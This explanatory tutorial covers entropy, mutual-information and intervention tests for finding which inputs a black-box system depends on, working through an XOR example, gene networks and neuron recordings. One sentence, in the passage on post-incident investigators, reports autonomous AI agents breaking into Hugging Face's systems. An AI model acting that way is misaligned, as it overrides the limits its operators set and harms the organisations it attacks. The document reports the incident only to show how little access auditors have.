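# How to find out which inputs a black-box system depends on: entropy tests and interventions

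## What it means for a system to depend on an input

A black box is a system that an observer studies without reading its internals. The observer can record its inputs and outputs, and perhaps set the inputs. A proprietary scoring program is a black box to the people it scores. A large neural network can be one even to an engineer who has every number in it, because the numbers come without an explanation. There are two families of methods for finding out which inputs a black box's output depends on. The first uses records of past inputs and outputs to measure entropy, which is how uncertain a variable is, and mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Both are expressed in bits. The second changes or removes inputs and compares the outputs.

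*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) gives an example of why it matters which inputs a system depends on. A moving company uses a program to help it hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, and they correlate with each other and with the decisions. The company may have a legal defence (business necessity) if the program uses lifting ability, but probably has none if it uses gender. The correlation between gender and hiring looks the same either way. In the paper's worked example, an analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value and finds that just as many women are hired. Doing the same to lifting ability raises the number, which suggests that the program uses lifting ability.

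Researchers have also tested whether language models that screen job applications depend on the candidate's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in first and last name, and had them answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. Across 24,024 paired postings per model, the answers differed by name, and the direction of the difference reversed from older models to newer ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese corporate setting. Deleting the name removed nearly all of the advantage that the models gave to female candidates. Instructing the models to disregard name and gender did not remove it, so an instruction to ignore an input is poor evidence that a model ignores it.

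### Watching a system and running it

All of these tests require that the observer can run the system on inputs they choose. Datta and colleagues call this black-box access and define it as complete control of the inputs and full view of the outputs, as in ordinary software testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that AI systems are well suited to this because anyone with access can query them repeatedly.

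Many observers have only a system's records and cannot run it. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire, and its maker keeps the calculation secret. The news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that being African-American raises the score even after allowing for criminal history and sex. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, added probation records to ProPublica's data and found that the score seems to fall with age along a bent line, whereas ProPublica's regression had assumed a straight one. After they subtracted the bent line, the remaining score did not necessarily depend on race. Nobody outside the company can check which analysis is right. The data lack all 12 questionnaire items on work and education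 and all 10 on substance abuse, and Rudin and colleagues concede that they cannot verify their hypotheses. If they had been allowed to run the program, they could have found the shape of the age term by changing only the age field.

Investigators who arrive after an incident are often in the same position. When autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). Even permission to query may not be enough. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) notes that providers update models silently, so an investigator may end up testing a different system from the one that did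 the damage. The paper uses "black-box access" to mean having the inputs, outputs and observable behaviour, with anything deeper at the provider's discretion. This is weaker than complete control and may not let the observer choose the inputs, and most of what follows depends on whether the observer can.

### Functional, statistical and causal dependence

"The output depends on this input" can mean several things, which can give different answers even for a system with only two inputs. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make each meaning precise by defining when an input does *not* matter. Here X₁, …, Xₙ are the inputs, Y is the output, f is the system's rule, and X₋ⱼ is all the inputs except Xⱼ.

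Functional dependence is a property of the rule. The output depends functionally on an input if it changes for at least one change of that input with all other inputs held fixed. Functional dependence is absent when some function g of the other inputs gives the same output everywhere, that is, f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every combination x. Probabilities play no part in this, and "every combination" includes combinations that never turn up in practice. One pair of differing runs therefore establishes dependence, while no number of uneventful runs short of the complete table rules it out. (If the box makes random choices of its own, as language models do when they sample words, the random draw counts as one more input, to hold fixed like the rest.)

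Statistical dependence is a property of the data. An input and an output are statistically dependent if knowing the input changes the probabilities of the output in the records. Three quantities measure it:

- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47.
- Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the entropy of Y, where H(Y|X) is the average entropy of Y that remains for someone who knows X. A fair bit and a copy of it that is wrong a quarter of the time have a mutual information of 0.19 bits.
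- Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is the mutual information that remains for someone who already knows Z. If X, Y and Z are exact copies of one fair bit, I(X;Y) is 1 bit and I(X;Y|Z) is 0.

Raskutti and colleagues use mutual information to define two ways an input can be statistically irrelevant. It is marginally irrelevant if I(Xⱼ;Y) = 0, meaning it carries no information about the output on its own. It is conditionally irrelevant if I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ) = 0, meaning it adds no information for someone who knows all the other inputs. Each quantity is zero exactly when the corresponding independence holds, an advantage over an ordinary correlation coefficient. For example, if X follows a bell curve centred on zero and Y = X², the correlation is zero even though X completely determines Y.

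A causal effect concerns what happens to the output when somebody sets the input. The notation for this is Judea Pearl's do-operator: do(X = x) means that X has the value x because someone put it there, whatever it would otherwise have been. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain how this differs from observing that X = x. An observed value of one input is also evidence about any inputs that correlate with it. A value that someone has imposed is no such evidence, so the other inputs keep their usual distribution. For two inputs with finitely many values:

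P(Y | X₁ = x₁) = Σ P(Y | x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | x₁), summing over x₂

P(Y | do(X₁ = x₁)) = Σ P(Y | x₁, x₂) · P(x₂), summing over x₂

Observing an input's value and setting it by intervention can give different probabilities for the output. For example, suppose a box outputs its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both inputs are fair bits and X₂ always equals X₁. Then P(Y = 1 | X₂ = 1) is 1, but P(Y = 1 | do(X₂ = 1)) is ½. The second input predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it. Raskutti and colleagues call an input causally irrelevant if P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every value x.

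"Cause" has a narrow sense here. Janzing and colleagues point out that Y is the program's output, not a fact about the world, and they distinguish an object's true features from the values fed into the program. An applicant's age affects her years of experience, but overwriting the age field doesn't change the experience field, so the causal picture of a black box is very simple. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) uses the same picture for a neural network, with the inputs on one level and an output that is an unknown function of them on the next. It also assumes that the inputs are independent of one another, but acknowledges that this may not hold for tabular data.

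Three tiny systems are enough to show how the notions of dependence differ. XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| System | Input in question | Functional dependence | Informative on its own | Informative given the other input | Setting it shifts the output's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X₁, and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ | X₂ | no | yes | no | no |
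| Y = ½X₁ + ½X₂, and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ | X₁ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Y = X₁ XOR X₂, with fair, independent bits | X₁ | yes | no | yes | no |

Each of the last three columns differs from the functional column in at least one row. The averaged system in the middle row comes from Raskutti and colleagues. Its rule uses X₁, but this can't be detected from the records because the two inputs are equal in every recorded case. The last cell of the XOR row reflects an average over runs. Changing only X₁ always flips the output, but X₂ is a coin toss, so the output has even odds whichever value X₁ is set to.

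Raskutti and colleagues prove two results about when these notions agree. If someone assigns an input at random, its marginal and causal irrelevance coincide, and randomised trials rely on this. Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide when the output is a noise-free function of the recorded inputs and the other inputs never determine the one in question (together with some smoothness conditions, since they work with continuous variables). The second result is easier to show for inputs with finitely many values. If the other inputs are held at some combination, every value of Xⱼ still occurs with it, and the box adds no noise, then Xⱼ can be uninformative there only if changing it leaves Y unchanged. If Xⱼ is uninformative at every combination, the rule does not use it.

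Example 3.1 in the paper is mistaken and should not be reused. It sets Y = X₁, makes X₂ in effect an independent coin toss, and claims that X₂ becomes informative about Y once X₁ is known. But X₁ already determines Y, so X₂ adds no information and the conditional mutual information is 0. The XOR system in the table, which also appears in the paper's Lemma 4, does show this effect. A summary table in the paper also lists XOR-type inputs as causally relevant, which contradicts the paper's own definition.

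### Components as boxes of their own

Every definition above also applies to any component inside a network, such as a unit or a layer, but studying a component requires different access. Its inputs are activations, the numbers that earlier parts of the network pass to it, and it has its own output. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places full activations in white-box access, along with the model's weights and architecture. Goyal and colleagues use a finer scale, which starts at the model's final output, goes on to the raw scores behind it, and then adds the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. An observer who can only read activations gets only recorded data about a component. To run the component on chosen inputs, the observer must also be able to overwrite the activations.

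### The XOR example

Researchers have known since at least 1994 that definitions of relevance can disagree. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) tried four definitions on a system called Correlated XOR, which has five on/off inputs and the output Y = X₁ XOR X₂. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. One definition, equivalent to marginal dependence, makes no input relevant. Another makes all five relevant, and the other two pick out only X₁. No definition returns X₁ and X₂, the two inputs in the rule. Records alone could not have justified that answer, because a box that used X₄ in place of X₂ could have produced the same data. John and colleagues responded by splitting relevance into two degrees. X₁ is strongly relevant because nothing can replace it, while X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant. Researchers still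 disagree about how to describe such stand-ins, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the answer depends on the application.

A small change to their system gives it a definite answer. Take four recorded inputs, A, B, C and D, each of them 0 or 1:

- A and B are fair bits, independent of each other.
- C is a copy of A that is wrong 10% of the time, at random.
- D is another fair bit, independent of everything else.
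- The output is Y = A XOR B.

C and D appear in the records, but no wire runs from them to Y.

| A | B | Y | Chance that C = 1 | Chance that D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 50% |

Each row occurs a quarter of the time. Y depends on A and B, because flipping either one while holding the other three inputs fixed flips Y in every row. Flipping C or D never changes Y. A method can go wrong here by missing A and B, since neither predicts Y on its own, or by naming C, which usually agrees with an input the system uses, much as gender was correlated with lifting ability at the moving company. D is a control for detecting methods that treat noise as a signal.

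C has a 10% error rate so that all 16 combinations of the four inputs occur, a property usually called full support. Each of the eight combinations in which C agrees with A occurs 11.25% of the time, and each of the other eight occurs 1.25% of the time. With enough records, readers can use the cases in which A and C differ to tell which of the two the output follows. If C were a perfect copy of A, a box that used C and B would produce the same records as this one.

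## Testing recorded data with entropy and mutual information

An observer who has only a system's records can test them for dependence in five steps:

1. Choose the output and the inputs to test.
2. Estimate how much information each input carries about the output.
3. Shuffle the records to see how large an estimate arises by chance.
4. Estimate again for someone who already knows the other inputs.
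5. Tighten the threshold to allow for the number of tests.

An observer who skipped step 4 would find no dependence in the XOR example, because no input carries information about the output on its own.

### Choosing the variables

Each record should pair one output with the inputs that could have affected it. For a program that scores people, a record holds one person's data and score. For a system that changes over time, such as a network of genes that switch one another on and off, the inputs are the states of all the genes at one moment and the output is the state of one gene at the next. If the output also depends on earlier states, those become extra inputs.

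Many tests also require the observer to reduce a measurement to a few values, which can hide a dependence. Sun, AlMomani and Bollt (2020), in *Data-Driven Learning of Boolean Networks and Functions by Optimal Causation Entropy Principle*, analysed the symptoms and diagnoses of 120 patients and reduced temperature to one bit, counting 38 °C or more as fever. This works if a diagnosis becomes steadily more likely, or steadily less likely, as temperature rises. If a box responded only to temperatures between 37 and 39 °C, the cut would split the responsive cases between the two groups, and the fever bit might carry no information about the response. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, note that any response to a two-valued input is a straight line, f(x) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)]x, so the bit cannot show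 a peak or a threshold in the original measurement.

### Choosing an estimator

Entropy and mutual information are defined in terms of probabilities, which the observer has to estimate. If the variables take only a few values, counting is enough. The observer uses the share of records with each combination of values as its probability, and then computes

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(Z) − H(X,Y,Z)

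where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Every additional yes/no input in Z doubles the number of combinations to count, so the records soon become thin.

Counting fails for continuous measurements because no two records have exactly the same values. The observer could sort the values into bins, but the answer then depends on the bins. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, use distances between records instead. For each record, their method does the following:

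- It finds the distance to the k-th nearest other record, where two records are close only if both their x values and their y values are close.
- It counts how many records lie within that distance in x alone (nₓ), whatever their y.
- It does the same for y alone (n_y).

If X and Y are unrelated, many records with a similar x have a very different y, so the counts are large. If they are closely related, records with a similar x mostly have a similar y as well, and the counts stay near k. With N records, the estimate is

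I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. (Dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits.) It might seem simpler to estimate the three entropies separately and combine them, but, as *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains, the errors in the three estimates probably don't cancel. Using one distance for all three avoids much of this problem. In Kraskov and colleagues' numerical trials, the estimate for independent variables was zero apart from random fluctuation, which is what a test for dependence needs.

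*Learning non-parametric Markov networks with mutual information* (2017) gives an extension to conditional mutual information, due to Vejmelka and Paluš. It counts neighbours in (X,Z), in (Y,Z) and in Z alone:

I(X;Y|Z) ≈ ψ(k) + average of [ψ(n_z + 1) − ψ(n_xz + 1) − ψ(n_yz + 1)]

*Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) adapts the nearest-neighbour approach to records that mix categories with measurements, such as a job application with a gender field and a salary.

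Neither counts nor distances work well when an input is an image or a long text. The observer can then train a classifier to predict the output and measure its error rate, e, on records that it did not see in training. Fano's inequality turns this error rate into a lower bound on the information. If the output has m possible values and h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e, then

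I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − h(e) − e log₂(m − 1)

For a yes/no output, the last term is zero. If the output is "yes" half the time and the classifier is right 90% of the time, the inputs carry at least 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Low accuracy doesn't show that the inputs carry little information, because the classifier may be unable to represent the rule. In the XOR example, a classifier that only adds up a separate contribution from each input can be right at most 75% of the time. That gives a bound of 0.189 bits, although A and B together carry 1 bit.

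The bound also doesn't carry over directly to step 4. The accuracy lost by training a classifier without an input can't be treated as the information that the input adds, because subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on the difference. Raskutti and colleagues prove that comparing predictions is equivalent to the conditional test if two conditions hold. The family of models must contain the true output probabilities, with or without the input, and those probabilities must be the only ones that minimise the loss. Logarithmic loss meets the second condition, and the difference between the best achievable losses is then exactly I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ). Squared error compares only average outputs, so it misses an input that changes how widely the output varies but not its average.

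### Comparing the estimate with shuffled records

With a finite number of records, even an unused input usually gets an estimate above zero. A permutation test shows how large that estimate can get by chance. The observer shuffles the values of one input among the records, leaves everything else in place and repeats the estimate. Many shuffles give a range of estimates for an input with no connection to the output. The input passes at the 5% level if its original estimate is higher than 95% of them. Sun, AlMomani and Bollt used this level and 1,000 shuffles. *CausationEntropy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026) presents a Python package that defaults to the same level and 200 shuffles. Users can choose among several estimators, including nearest neighbours and formulas for bell-curve (Gaussian) or count data.

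A complete shuffle suits step 2 better than step 4. Suppose the observer wants to know whether C in the XOR example adds anything for someone who knows A. C agrees with A in 90% of the records, but only half the time after a complete shuffle. The shuffle breaks the link between C and A as well as any link between C and Y, so the range of chance scores comes from data unlike the real data, and the threshold may be wrong. Shuffling C only among records that agree on all the conditioning inputs preserves its link with A, but a group with one record has nothing to shuffle. Such groups become more common as conditioning inputs are added, because three yes/no inputs make 8 groups and 19 make 524,288. Perhaps for this reason, Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014), in *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, shuffle the whole series even when they condition, and so does the 2020 method.

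### Conditioning on the other inputs

In the XOR example, the output is Y = A XOR B, C is a copy of A that is wrong 10% of the time, and D is noise. With unlimited records, the information that each input carries about Y, in bits, is:

| What the observer already knows | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | – | 0.531 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.531 | – | 0 |
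| All three other inputs | 0.469 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When no other input is known, every input scores 0, so the box seems to ignore all four. When B is known, A determines Y and scores the full 1 bit. But C now scores 0.531 bits, because it predicts A correctly nine times in ten. An observer who conditioned only on B would wrongly conclude that the box uses C. Only the last row shows the correct wiring, with A and B scoring above 0 and C and D scoring exactly 0.

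Conditioning on another known input can therefore raise or lower a score. Conditioning on B raises C's score from 0 to 0.531, and adding A lowers it back to 0. Because leaving out an input can make a score too high or too low, the procedure conditions on all the other inputs.

The scores in the last row do not measure importance. A and B have the same role in the rule, but A scores less than half as much as B because C already supplies most of the information A would add. If C were wrong only 1% of the time, A would score 0.081 bits, and an observer would need many more records to distinguish that from 0.

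### Why a zero means that the input is unused

The last row is right because of a general result. If the output is a noise-free function of the recorded inputs, Y = f(X₁, …, Xₙ), each input has finitely many values, and the data have full support, then I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ) = 0 exactly when f does not depend on Xⱼ.

The proof starts from the definition:

I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ) = H(Y|X₋ⱼ) − H(Y|X₁, …, Xₙ)

The last term is 0, because someone who knows all the inputs knows the output. What remains is an average over the combinations z that the other inputs can take:

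H(Y|X₋ⱼ) = Σ p(z) · H(Y|X₋ⱼ = z)

No term in this sum is negative, and full support makes every p(z) positive, so the sum is 0 only if H(Y|X₋ⱼ = z) is 0 for every z. The output then has a single value, g(z), at each z. By full support, every value of Xⱼ occurs together with z, so f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) everywhere, and f ignores Xⱼ. In the other direction, if f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ), the other inputs determine the output and the sum is 0. ∎

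The second half of the proof holds even when some combinations of inputs never occur. If the box is noise-free and the records include every input, an unused input always scores 0, however strongly it correlates with the others. A positive score is therefore good evidence of dependence even when combinations are missing, but a score of 0 is then only weak evidence that the input is unused. Real data often have such gaps. In the patients' records, Sun, AlMomani and Bollt found that three symptoms determine whether a patient has an inflamed bladder. Two of the eight combinations of those symptoms never occur among the 120 patients, so the rule for those two is unknown.

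For such a box, a positive score from counting doesn't need a permutation test. The score can be positive only if two records have the same values for all the other inputs but different outputs. These two records provide the same evidence as a paired toggle, without anyone intervening. A permutation test becomes necessary when the box is noisy or when the observer conditions on fewer inputs.

If the box adds noise, the same reasoning shows that the score is 0 exactly when changing the input never changes the output's probabilities. This result is slightly weaker, because an input the box uses every time can still score 0, as A would in the XOR example if nobody recorded B.

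Lemma 1 of Raskutti and colleagues is the version for continuous inputs. It too requires that the output be noise-free and that the other inputs never determine Xⱼ. In addition, with the other inputs held fixed, the function must be absolutely continuous in Xⱼ, which rules out jumps, and Xⱼ must have a positive probability density almost everywhere in its range.

Under these conditions, the conditional mutual information is 0 exactly when the function's slope in Xⱼ is 0 almost everywhere in the data. A zero slope implies that the function doesn't depend on Xⱼ only if the range of Xⱼ is also a single unbroken interval, which the lemma doesn't state. For example, suppose Xⱼ falls either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and the output is 0 in the lower range and 1 in the upper. The slope is 0 at every point in the data, but the output depends on Xⱼ.

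### Correcting for many tests

An observer who tests 100 unused inputs at the 5% level should expect about five of them to be wrongly reported as used. Collecting more records does not reduce this number. In Sun, Taylor and Bollt's simulations, the share of absent links that their method wrongly reported settled at the level of the test as the data grew. Some of their networks had 200 nodes with about 10 inputs each, so about 2,000 links were real and roughly 38,000 were absent. A test at the 1% level would wrongly report about 380 of the absent links.

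The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. It keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below the original level, but it makes weak inputs hard to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the inputs that pass. The observer chooses a tolerable share, q, and ranks the p-values (the probability that an unrelated input would score at least as high) from smallest to largest. The observer then finds the last rank i at which the p-value is at most q × i/m and accepts every input up to that rank. The limit holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

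Any correction for multiple tests also requires enough shuffles. The smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is 1 in 201, or about 0.005. With 20 inputs, a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level requires a p-value of at most 0.0025, so no input could count as significant. One thousand shuffles are enough for 50 inputs.

### REVEAL: searching for a set of inputs that explains the output

Conditioning on all the other inputs takes a great many records when there are dozens of them. An alternative is to look for a small set of inputs that explains the output completely. Liang, Fuhrman and Somogyi (1998), in *REVEAL, a general reverse engineering algorithm for inference of genetic network architectures*, did this for Boolean networks, simplified models in which each gene is on or off and a logical rule sets its next state. REVEAL works as follows for each gene:

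1. Compute the entropy of the gene's next state.
2. Compute the mutual information between that next state and each single gene. If one of them equals the entropy from step 1, that gene explains everything, and the search stops.
3. Otherwise, try every pair of genes, then every set of three, and so on until the information in some set equals the entropy.
4. Read the rule off the records by listing the next state for each combination of the chosen inputs.

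Liang and colleagues work through a network of three genes. Gene 1 copies gene 2's previous state. Gene 2 turns on if gene 1 or gene 3 was on, and gene 3 turns on if at least two of the three were on.

| Gene | Entropy of its next state | Most information in one gene | Most in a pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 (gene 2) | – | – |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 (genes 1 and 3) | – |
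| 3 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The search also solves the XOR example. The single inputs all score 0. Among the pairs, A and B score 1 bit, B and C score 0.531 bits, and the rest score 0. The entropy of Y is 1 bit, so REVEAL stops at A and B. With few records, it might also accept B and C, because the two pairs explain Y equally well until C differs from A. The chance that C has agreed with A in every record is 35% after 10 records and 0.5% after 50.

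Liang and colleagues tested REVEAL on 150 random networks of 50 genes, in which each gene had one, two or three inputs. REVEAL found a single, correct rule for every one-input gene after 20 pairs of successive states, for every two-input gene after 60, and for every three-input gene after 100. Even 100 pairs cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible states of a 50-gene network. The test rules included XOR, although Liang and colleagues doubted that it occurs in biology.

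Conditions were favourable because the networks had no noise. The true inputs always passed, and the only possible mistake was to accept other sets as well. With noise, even the true inputs leave some entropy unexplained, so the exact equality in step 2 fails and the observer has to choose how large a difference to tolerate. The number of sets to search also grows quickly, from 19,600 sets of three for 50 genes to about 166 million for 1,000 genes.

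### Causation entropy: adding one input at a time

Optimal causation entropy replaces this search with a greedy one, which takes the best single step each time and never compares whole sets. Sun, Taylor and Bollt define the causation entropy from one component to another as the conditional mutual information between the first component's present state and the second's next state, given the present states of a chosen set of components. If that set contains only the receiving component, the quantity is transfer entropy, an older and widely used measure. The algorithm has two stages:

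- **Adding.** Start with an empty set. Find the input with the most information about the output, given the inputs already in the set, and add it if it passes a permutation test. Stop when no input passes.
- **Pruning.** Go through the set and remove any input that adds no information to the rest of the set.

For a gene with three inputs in a network of 50, the greedy search takes about 200 estimates if all goes well, compared with nearly 21,000 for REVEAL. Each estimate also conditions on only a few inputs. In simulations with 200 records and about 10 inputs per node, the greedy search made almost no errors as the networks grew, while a method that conditions on every other node became extremely inaccurate once there were more nodes than records. The simulated systems were linear with Gaussian noise, so a formula could give the entropies from covariances. The comparison therefore doesn't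 show how the methods perform when entropy is harder to estimate.

The greedy search saves work, but the proof that it finds the right inputs needs an extra assumption. Every true input must give some information about the output, whichever other inputs are already known. A box that adds two fair bits satisfies this, since each bit gives half a bit of information on its own and a full bit once the other is known. The XOR example violates it because all four inputs score 0 at the first step, so the search stops and returns no inputs. With a 5% threshold, there is at most a 20% chance that some input passes by luck. If that input is A, B or C, the search still finds the true inputs, and the pruning stage removes C if it was added first.

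Sun, AlMomani and Bollt applied the greedy search to random Boolean networks with three inputs per gene and found that errors fell towards zero as the records grew. This is a little surprising, because 16 of the 256 possible three-input rules depend on their inputs but give no information through any single input if the inputs are fair and independent. A network of 50 genes should contain about three such rules. Presumably the genes in a running network are neither fair nor independent, so single inputs carry some information that the first step of the search can detect.

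### An application to recorded neurons

*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) uses a related greedy search on recordings of real neurons. At each step, it also adds the input that most reduces the uncertainty about the output, but it measures uncertainty with a fitted model. The model matches how often the output neuron fires and how often it fires together with each chosen input, and is otherwise as random as possible. This makes it a logistic model, in which the inputs' separate contributions add up. Fitting a new model for every candidate at every step would be slow, so Lynn approximates each candidate's effect with a formula and fits only one model per step.

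Among 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, the best single input explained 17% of the typical neuron's entropy, and 15 inputs explained half. With 214 inputs, the model explained over 90% and correctly predicted how often the neuron fired together with each of the others. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, five inputs explained 62%. Lynn concludes that neurons mostly respond to each input separately. The selected inputs may not be connected to the output neuron, because, as he acknowledges, an unrecorded neuron can make two others fire together by driving both.

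Safaai and Sabatini show that a high score does not rule out rules like XOR, even though the model gets no information from XOR with fair, independent inputs. XOR and OR give different outputs only when both inputs are 1. Neurons are silent most of the time, so this combination can be rare. A neuron that computes XOR then looks almost the same as one that computes OR, which can be described well by separate contributions from each input. In one of their examples, a model without interactions scored 0.86 out of 1 on an XOR-like response when one combination was rare, and 0.00 when all combinations were equally common. Correlation between inputs has a similar effect. In simulations where the output depended only on an interaction between inputs, the model captured none of the available information when the inputs were independent, and about 84% when they were binary with a correlation of 0.9.

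Safaai and Sabatini suggest keeping the estimated response to each combination of inputs and recomputing the score as if all combinations were equally common. They tried this on small groups of hippocampal neurons that seemed to respond to their inputs separately, and after the reweighting about half of the groups no longer seemed to. They had chosen groups in which the simple model did especially well, so the result does not show how common interactions are in the hippocampus.

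## How much data the entropy tests need and what they can guarantee

The scores in the XOR example are for unlimited records. With a limited number, entropy estimated by counting is usually too low, and mutual information too high. Some limits remain even with more records, and they matter most when inputs are continuous or numerous.

### Why counting overestimates information

Entropy estimated from a finite sample is too low on average. For example, two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives the correct value of 1 bit, so the average estimate is ½ bit. For a variable with r possible values and N records, the average shortfall is about (r − 1)/(2N) nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount to the estimate. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) compares this correction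 with other methods.

Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). The pair has more possible values than either variable alone, so the estimate of H(X,Y) is too low by the largest amount, and subtracting it makes the mutual information estimate too high. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) shows that the error is about (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N) nats, where r and s are the numbers of possible values of X and Y and N is the number of samples.

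For conditional mutual information, the same error arises in every group of records that agree on Z. A group of n records has an error of (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n and a weight of n/N in the average, so it contributes (r − 1)(s − 1)/2N whatever its size. With K groups, the total is

bias ≈ K(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Suppose X and Y are yes/no variables and the observer conditions on a set Z of nine yes/no inputs. There are 2⁹ = 512 groups, so with 10,000 records the bias is 512/(2 × 10,000 × 0.693) = 0.037 bits. An unused input would look as informative as a copy of the output that is wrong 39% of the time. Each yes/no input added to Z doubles the bias.

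A permutation test largely accounts for this bias if the observer shuffles within groups, because the shuffled records then have a similar bias. Correcting the bias matters more when the observer compares the scores of different inputs. An input with ten values has nine times the bias of a yes/no input, so it can rank higher without being more informative.

The formula assumes that every combination of X, Y and Z occurs. If some are missing, *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) replaces (r − 1)(s − 1) with a smaller number, the effective degrees of freedom. In a noise-free box with every input recorded, many combinations are impossible. An unused input then scores exactly 0, so there is no bias to subtract. A used input's score equals H(Y|Z). Counting underestimates this entropy, so subtracting the usual correction would increase the error. Observers should therefore check whether identical inputs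 ever give different outputs before applying the correction.

### When most groups are nearly empty

The correction is only the first term of a series. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* points out that the later terms depend on the unknown probabilities. These terms matter when many combinations are rare. For example, with 10,000 records and 14 yes/no inputs in Z, the formula gives a bias of 1.2 bits, which is more than the 1 bit a yes/no output can carry.

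*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared four corrections on the same tables of counts. In well-filled tables, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between random seeds. In sparse tables it averaged 3.7 bits, and some corrected values were as low as −3.2 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so these values are obviously wrong. The other corrections failed without giving impossible values, so their errors are harder to notice.

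In extremely sparse data, the uncorrected estimate is too low instead. With 19 fair, independent yes/no inputs in Z and 10,000 records, about 98% of the records are alone in their group. A group with one record shows no variation in the output, so it adds nothing to the score. The score for a yes/no output therefore can't exceed about 0.02 bits, even for an input that changes the output every time.

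### Why continuous inputs need extra assumptions

If Z is continuous, almost every record is alone in its group, however many records there are. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that this problem has no general solution. If a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then it detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time. This holds for any number of records, even if all the variables lie within known limits.

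The proof works by hiding X inside Z. For example, let Z be an income and X a yes/no answer, and suppose the twentieth decimal place of the income is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Someone who knows the exact income also knows the answer, so X adds no information. But these records are almost identical to records in which the last digits don't encode the answer and X affects Y. A test could examine that digit, but the answer could be hidden in a later one.

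Only Z has to be continuous for the result to hold. If Z has two values, the observer can test each group separately, and shuffling gives a valid threshold in each. Rounding the income into bands makes Z discrete, but the test then controls only for the band, not the exact income. An unused input that tracks the exact income still carries information about the output within a band, so the test may wrongly count it as used.

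A nearest-neighbour estimate treats records with similar values of Z as if the values were equal. If the relationship between X and Z bends sharply, this can produce a milder version of the same mistake, even in data such as real incomes, where nobody expects hidden answers. Every useful test therefore has to rely on some assumption about the data.

### Knockoffs: knowing how the inputs are distributed

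Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable if the observer knows the distribution of X given Z. The observer can draw a replacement for each value of X from that distribution, without looking at the output, and compute the score again. Repeating this many times shows how high an unused input can score. In the XOR example, each replacement for A would equal C with probability 0.9, which preserves the link between A and C.

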